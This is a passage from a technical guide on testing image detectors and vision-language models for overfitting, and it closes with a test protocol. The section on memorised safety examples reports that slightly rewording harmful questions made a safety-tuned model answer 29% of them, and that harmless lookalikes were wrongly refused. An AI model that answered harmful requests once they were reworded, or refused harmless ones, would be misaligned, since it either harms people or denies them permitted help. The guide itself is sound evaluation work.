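2. Prepare a separate test for each goal: understanding synthetic images, recognising them, judging risky content and, if needed, resisting altered images. Include harmless images that look risky.
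3. Train a small model several times with new data at 0%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, and fill the rest with ordinary data. Repeat at least one run with a different random seed to see how much the scores vary by chance.
4. Discard every share that exceeds the limit. Of the rest, take the smallest one whose scores are within chance variation of the best.
5. Train again at that share with half of the new images, each shown twice as often. If the scores drop, collecting more images will probably help more than raising the share.
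6. At the chosen share, vary the proportion of real to synthetic images within each label, and compare mixing throughout with training in sequence.
7. Repeat the best two mixes on the full-size model, because the best share may change with size. If the real images are private, test how easily an outsider can identify them.

The invented scores below show how the choice might go for 10,000 labelled images and one million draws.

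| Share of new data | Repeats per image | Recognising synthetic images | Judging risky images | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 55 | 60 | 80.0 |
| 1% | 1 | 66 | 66 | 79.8 |
| 3% | 3 | 72 | 71 | 79.3 |
| 10% | 10 | 75 | 74 | 78.2 |
| 30% | 30 | 76 | 72 | 75.5 |

A 3-point limit on the loss of general ability rules out 30%. If scores vary by about one point between seeds, 10% is clearly better than 3% at both judging risky images and recognising synthetic ones, though it lowers general ability by another 1.1 points. Between 10% and 30%, judgement of risky images gets worse while recognition of synthetic ones still improves slightly, which an average of the two scores would hide. With thirty repeats per image, memorisation is the first explanation to check for the decline.

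## Overfitting and how to detect it

Overfitting means learning features peculiar to the training data that fail on new data. A model that sees an image thirty times may memorise it, but repetition is only one cause of overfitting. Trainers normally test a model on a random part of their collection that they set aside, but this often misses overfitting. If every synthetic image in the collection comes from one generator, or every one is a PNG file, the test images share that feature, and a model that relies on it scores well in both training and testing. To catch overfitting, a tester needs images that differ from the training images in a known way.

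### The traces of one generator

Each image generator leaves faint, distinctive patterns in its output. A detector trained on one generator can bring its loss close to zero by learning only these patterns, so it doesn't need to learn what generated images have in common. Its accuracy is then almost perfect on images from that generator but much lower on images from others.

Many detectors were trained on images from ProGAN, a 2018 generator. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Consistency Matters*, tested eight of these detectors on Chameleon, a set of about 26,000 realistic pictures that includes output from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2. Their accuracy ranged from 56.6% to 59.8%. About 57% of Chameleon's pictures are real, so a program that called everything real would have done about as well. Seven of the eight detectors called almost everything real and recognised at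 most about 6% of the fakes. These results assume that the paper's labels for accuracy on real and fake pictures are swapped, because the published figures match the totals only that way.

The LTD detector compares the vectors that neighbouring layers of a frozen CLIP encoder compute for an image, because the vectors change more abruptly between layers for AI-generated images than for real ones. Its results show that testing a detector on images from generators not used in training can still be misleading.

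| LTD's training generator | Test images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | ProGAN | 100.0 |
| ProGAN | 16 sets from older generators, including ProGAN | 96.9 |
| ProGAN | Chameleon | 58.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 13 sets from Stable Diffusion and its relatives | 99.5 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Chameleon | 74.0 |
| A fast version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Chameleon | 75.7 |

A developer who saw only the 96.9% or the 99.5% would have concluded that the detector works on generators it wasn't trained on. The generators in those tests were too old, or too closely related to the training generator, to reveal the problem. Chameleon's images are much larger than the usual test images, so part of the drop may come from image size.

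Newer training images did not help every detector. At best, LTD gained 17 points, D³ 16 and UnivFD 11, while the other five gained less than 5 points or nothing. The three that improved most all use CLIP's features, but so does ForgeLens, which did not improve. LTD had the best result, 75.7%, but it still missed 31% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 19% of the real pictures, which is far too many false alarms for a platform where most uploads are real.

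Image generators are changing in kind as well as quality. Multimodal language models can now draw images with the same network that handles text. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that these images were harder to detect than those from diffusion models, which refine an image step by step from noise. They gave the same 2,000 harmless prompts to two diffusion models and five multimodal language models. For images made from COCO captions, a detector built on SigLIP 2 recognised more than 81% of the diffusion images, but only 60.0% of those from the multimodal model VILA-U and 47.8% of those from another, Janus.

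The difference came largely from the training data. When Leng and colleagues trained another detector, DE-FAKE, on 21,000 photographs and 21,000 synthetic images drawn equally from all seven generators, it recognised over 90% of the images from each. When all 21,000 synthetic images came from Janus, it was nearly perfect on Janus and poor on most of the others. Since the number of images was the same, the improvement on the other generators came from the variety of the training images, much as using several generators helped PolyGen in pre-training. But the seven-generator version was not tested on any generator outside its training set, so its result is only weak evidence of how well it would recognise images from a new one.

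A detector can miss more images from a generator it was trained on when the prompts change. When Leng and colleagues added scene details to the prompts, the share of TokenFlow images that this version of DE-FAKE recognised fell from 93.4% to 79.9%, though for one of the diffusion models it stayed at 99.7%. Testing only on images made from short captions would not have revealed the drop.

### Detectors built on frozen CLIP features

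A detector with fewer trainable parameters has fewer ways to fit one generator's quirks. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues applied this idea in *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2024). Like Zhou and colleagues later, they trained only a linear classifier on a frozen encoder's vectors, in this case from CLIP's next-to-last layer. They trained it on photographs paired with images that one generator made from the photographs' captions. Their detector beat the best earlier ones by 6% in AUC on unfamiliar generators and by 13% on compressed or resized images. Ten pairs were enough for an AUC above 85% on most families of generator, though not on commercial tools such as DALL·E 3 and Adobe Firefly.

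The choice of training images still mattered when the encoder was frozen. The table shows the AUC on commercial generators for four training sets, with and without randomly resized and compressed copies of the images. LSUN is a photograph collection that many ProGAN-based detectors use.

| Photographs and generator | Without altered copies | With altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| COCO and Latent Diffusion | 80.5 | 87.0 |
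| COCO and ProGAN | 65.6 | 82.3 |
| LSUN and Latent Diffusion | 65.6 | 80.3 |
| LSUN and ProGAN | 44.7 | 67.5 |

The choice of real photographs for training affected the results about as much as the choice of generator. When trained on LSUN photographs and ProGAN images, the classifier more often than not rated fakes from commercial generators as less likely to be fake than real photographs, even though CLIP's features were good. Adding altered copies of the training images improved the results in every row of the table, with almost no downside.

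Accuracy also revealed an early sign of overfitting that AUC does not detect. As the number of training pairs grew, AUC rose to a plateau, but accuracy at the standard threshold of 0.5 sometimes fell on unfamiliar generators. The classifier still ranked the images well, but its scores had shifted, so the threshold that suited the training generator no longer suited the others. Testers should therefore report accuracy at the threshold the product will use.

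Yang and colleagues found that a detector using CLIP's middle layers averaged 95.5% on three collections, compared with 90.0% for the deepest layers and 63.6% for the shallowest. This makes sense because CLIP's final layers learn to match images with captions, which seldom mention an image's origin. An encoder trained only on ImageNet did much worse than CLIP. The researchers attribute the gap to the size of CLIP's training set, but CLIP also learned from captions instead of class labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

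### Watermarks, file formats and image sizes

A shortcut is a feature that separates the classes in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. In DIRE's training data, for example, JPEG compression distinguishes the photographs from the generated images.

A model that has learned a shortcut tends to learn less about harder features, because examples it already gets right contribute little to training, as with the CLIP loss. With the usual two-class loss, the gradient has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right label. If the file format alone raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01.

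Watermarks are the most obvious shortcut. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 puts a visible watermark on its videos. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models could tell real videos of soft, close-up sounds, such as tapping and cutting, from generated ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 95.8% of the Sora 2 videos as fake with the watermark and 25.0% without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79.2% to 24.7%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed, but only because they called more than nine in ten of the videos real with or without the watermark. The average across the four models fell by about 30 percentage points.

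The researchers did not train any of these models, so the result does not show that a particular training run caused the fault. A watermark is good evidence that an image is fake, but anyone can crop it out, and a model fine-tuned on watermarked fakes is unlikely to learn much else. Trainers should remove watermarks from their data and, as a test, paste them onto real photographs. If the model then classifies the photographs as fake, it has learned to detect the watermark.

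Overfitting to file format requires a subtler test. If a detector calls more synthetic images real after compression, it may have learned that compression means "real", or the compression may have destroyed the generator's traces. Compressing photographs separates the two explanations, because photographs have no such traces to lose. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) applied both tests to a detector trained on GenImage, a popular dataset of JPEG photographs and uncompressed synthetic images. Compression made the detector more likely to call synthetic images real and also better at recognising photographs, so it had partly learned to recognise JPEG files.

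Unequal file formats can also distort a test of a detector that has had no training. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), heavy compression seemed to improve one method's results on GenImage because the photographs were already JPEG files, so further compression affected them less than the generated images. Equalising the formats changed the measured effect of compression but not the ranking of the methods. Unequal formats are therefore most misleading when a test is used to claim that a detector withstands compression.

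Image size is a similar shortcut, since many generators produce only a few fixed sizes while photographs vary. Subject matter and the amount of fine detail can also reveal which images are fake. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) describes several remedies, such as making each fake by reconstructing a real photograph, so that the two match in content and, in one method, in fine detail. It also warns that detectors can still overfit to shortcuts nobody has identified. Equalising the data is worth the small effort, but it does not replace a test on images from another source.

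### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving or levels off, however long training lasts. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes a different pattern in adversarial training, called robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on new images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then declines, even though the loss on the altered training images keeps falling. A likely reason is that the model has to fit every small alteration of each training image, which takes more data than fitting the images alone.

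The table converts their error rates into robust accuracies. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Perturbation budget | Best during training (%) | End of training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

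The researchers used the test images to pick the best point in training, which makes its result look slightly better than it should. But on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, chance variation is only about half a percentage point, far less than the 8-point decline. The final ImageNet figure is less certain because it varied by about 9 percentage points over the last passes through the training data.

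Early stopping, or keeping the version of the model that did best on validation images, recovers the lost accuracy. With it, the plain method from 2017 reached 56.8% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES, a later method that had seemed a substantial advance. TRADES fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, so its apparent advantage had come from stopping at the right time.

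Rice and colleagues also tried penalizing large parameters, covering parts of the images and blending pairs of images, but none of these did better than early stopping. A larger network and a smoother learning-rate schedule did not prevent the decline either. The exception was extra images without human labels, which gave higher robust accuracy at some points in training, although the results fluctuated so much that the trainer still had to choose the point carefully. Generated images could provide this extra data.

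To detect robust overfitting, the trainer attacks a fixed set of validation images after each pass through the training data and records the robust accuracy. With 50,000 training images and 1,000 validation images, this adds about 2% to the compute if the training and validation attacks use the same number of steps. Clean accuracy can't replace this test because it can keep rising while robust accuracy falls.

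CLIP encoders rarely train long enough to show this pattern. In the main comparisons of TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP, the encoders trained for two passes through ImageNet, whereas the decline on CIFAR-10 began after about a hundred. Adversarial training that repeats a small set of risky images thirty times would be more likely to cause overfitting.

CLIP encoders overfit to the subjects in the training set even after short training. In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy on TinyImageNet and lowered it on other datasets. TeCoA made the model more robust on other datasets but much less accurate on clean images, and it moved the parameters further from those of the original CLIP than ordinary fine-tuning did.

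One remedy adds a term to the training loss that keeps the model's predictions for an altered image close to those of the frozen original CLIP for the same image. On average across 15 other datasets, it raised robust accuracy by 5.0 points and clean accuracy by 8.7 points over the best earlier method. However, the original CLIP may misclassify the altered image, which makes its predictions an imperfect target. FARE avoids this problem by using the original CLIP's vector for the unaltered image as the target. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes FARE as a way to reduce the overfitting seen in TeCoA.

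A model can overfit even when its whole encoder is frozen. Adversarial prompt tuning trains only a few vectors, which replace the handwritten text describing each class. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) found that this improves robustness on the classes used in training but generalises poorly to others. Testing on new images of the same classes would not reveal this overfitting, so the test also needs new classes.

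### Memorised safety examples

Safety datasets are small, and their harmful and harmless requests often differ in wording as well as in meaning. A model can therefore reduce its loss by associating certain phrases with refusal instead of learning which requests are harmful. It will then refuse harmless requests that contain those phrases and answer harmful ones that don't.

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 after fine-tuning on VLGuard, a dataset whose harmful and harmless questions tend to be phrased differently. The fine-tuned model refused almost all the harmful test questions in their original wording, but answered 29% of them when the researchers reworded them slightly to resemble the harmless training questions. Other paraphrases had little effect, so the model had learned the dataset's phrasing and was not simply confused by new wording. Rewording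 harmless questions to resemble the harmful training questions made the model refuse them.

One proposed remedy is machine unlearning, which reduces the influence of harmful answers instead of teaching a fixed refusal, so the model has no refusal label to link to a question's wording. Unlearning reduced attack success by up to 60% and unnecessary refusals by more than 84%. Any trainer can first try the simpler step of writing a harmless question in the same style for every harmful one.

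Refusals can also depend on the task. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on 15,401 harmful items, posed as questions about an image and as requests to locate something in it. The models refused the requests to locate things much less often than the questions. Fine-tuning that included harmless examples answered by the model itself improved safety on both tasks and in an unfamiliar subject area, while limiting unnecessary refusals.

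Another useful test pairs harmful images with harmless requests. Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) argue in *DUAL-Bench* that the model should do the harmless part of the task and warn about the rest. Many models instead refused outright or completed the task unsafely, as one would expect if they had learned only to refuse or comply.

### Hallucinating on familiar pictures

Models can memorise pictures too. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* by building POPEv2 from 500 COCO photographs of the kind developers use for training. They asked models whether an object was present in each original photograph and in a copy where a black patch covered that object. LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised 95.4% of the visible objects but correctly answered "no" for only 49.0% of the covered ones. Larger versions of Qwen2-VL did worse on the covered objects, with 94.2% correct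 at 2 billion parameters, 77.8% at 7 billion and 64.2% at 72 billion.

These figures alone do not prove memorisation. A model could infer from the rest of the scene that a black patch on a desk in front of a seated person probably hides a laptop. A comparison in the appendix of *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) provides better evidence. LLaVA-1.5 did better on photographs from COCO's validation set, which it had not seen in training, than on training photographs prepared the same way. The model should infer objects from context equally often in both sets, so the difference suggests that training on the photographs made it rely less on what they show. The comparison covered only one model, from 2023.

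They also traced the error to the output head, which turns the model's final vector into a word. Linear classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors detected a covered dog with at least 94.9% accuracy, but the model's own answers were right only 80.8% of the time. The information had reached the last layer, but the output head failed to use it. The head favoured objects that often appear with those in the picture, such as a television when the picture shows a remote control.

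The researchers therefore froze everything except the output head. They had the model describe its training images again, found the phrases that mentioned objects not in the images, and trained the head to make those phrases less likely and the correct captions more likely.

| Training of LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Parameters updated | Processor-hours | F1 on POPEv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81.9 |
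| All parameters | 6.7 billion | 26 | 80.4 |
| Small matrices added throughout | 0.02 billion | 26 | 77.6 |
| Output head only | 0.13 billion | 10 | 83.4 |

The small added matrices had the fewest parameters and did worst, so which part of the model is trained matters more than the number of parameters. This favours finding the faulty part first and freezing the rest. The result doesn't support training the output heads in every case, because a fault in the encoder would require training the encoder and freezing the heads.

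### A test protocol

Most of these faults show up as a gap between two scores, one on familiar material and one on material that differs in a single respect. The tester can run the comparisons that suit the model's purpose:

| Score on familiar material | Score to compare it with | What a large drop suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the training generators | Images from held-out generators | Traces of particular generators |
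| Test images as collected | The same images in one format and size, without watermarks | Shortcuts |
| Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end | Robust overfitting |
| Robust accuracy under the training attack | Robust accuracy under held-out attacks | Protection against one attack only |
| Safety requests as worded in the dataset | Reworded requests, and the same requests as another task | Memorised wording |
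| Risky images | Harmless lookalikes | Reaction to looks, not to harm |
| New images with an object covered | Training images with an object covered | Memorised pictures |
| Images from the training period | Later images | Outdated training data |

The order of work matters, because every look at a test set makes it a little more familiar:

1. Before training, set aside two groups of test data, one for choosing settings and checkpoints and one for a single final test. Split by source. A photograph, its synthetic match and every edited copy belong in the same group.
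2. Hold out at least two generators. One should be newer than the training generators and work differently, such as a multimodal language model if the training images come from diffusion models. Use both short and detailed prompts.
3. Save real and synthetic test images in the same format and size, then swap the formats and repeat the test. Remove watermarks from the fakes and add them to some photographs.
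4. During adversarial training, run a cheap attack on the validation images after each pass. At the end, attack the finished model itself with a different method and more steps. This applies to detectors too, since De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, found that attacks transfer poorly between CLIP-based detectors and older networks.
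5. For each category of risk, collect harmless images that look similar, such as a toy gun or a kitchen knife in use, and requests that share the wording of harmful ones.
6. Report every set separately, at the threshold the product will use, with false alarms as well as detections.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* is a good example of how to choose safety test sets. Its harmful items come from unused examples of a training dataset (659), a dataset kept out of training (14,578) and an unfamiliar subject area (164), so a reader can see how well the training generalizes. It also includes 600 harmless controls and a test of general ability to locate objects. A pooled score would be misleading, because one dataset supplies 95% of the harmful items. There are also rather few controls. With 300 of them, a refusal rate of 5% has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a rise to 7%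 could easily be due to chance.

Data collected after training is the only test set that no trainer can prepare in advance. Every few months, the tester should collect new uploads and images from newly released generators, and have people label the uploads. Each batch also needs new real photographs, because phones increasingly enhance pictures with AI and a detector may start to flag them. With 1,000 images per batch and accuracy near 80%, the difference between two batches has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a drop of 4 points is worth investigating. After a batch has been used for testing, it can be added to the training data and the next batch used as the test set.
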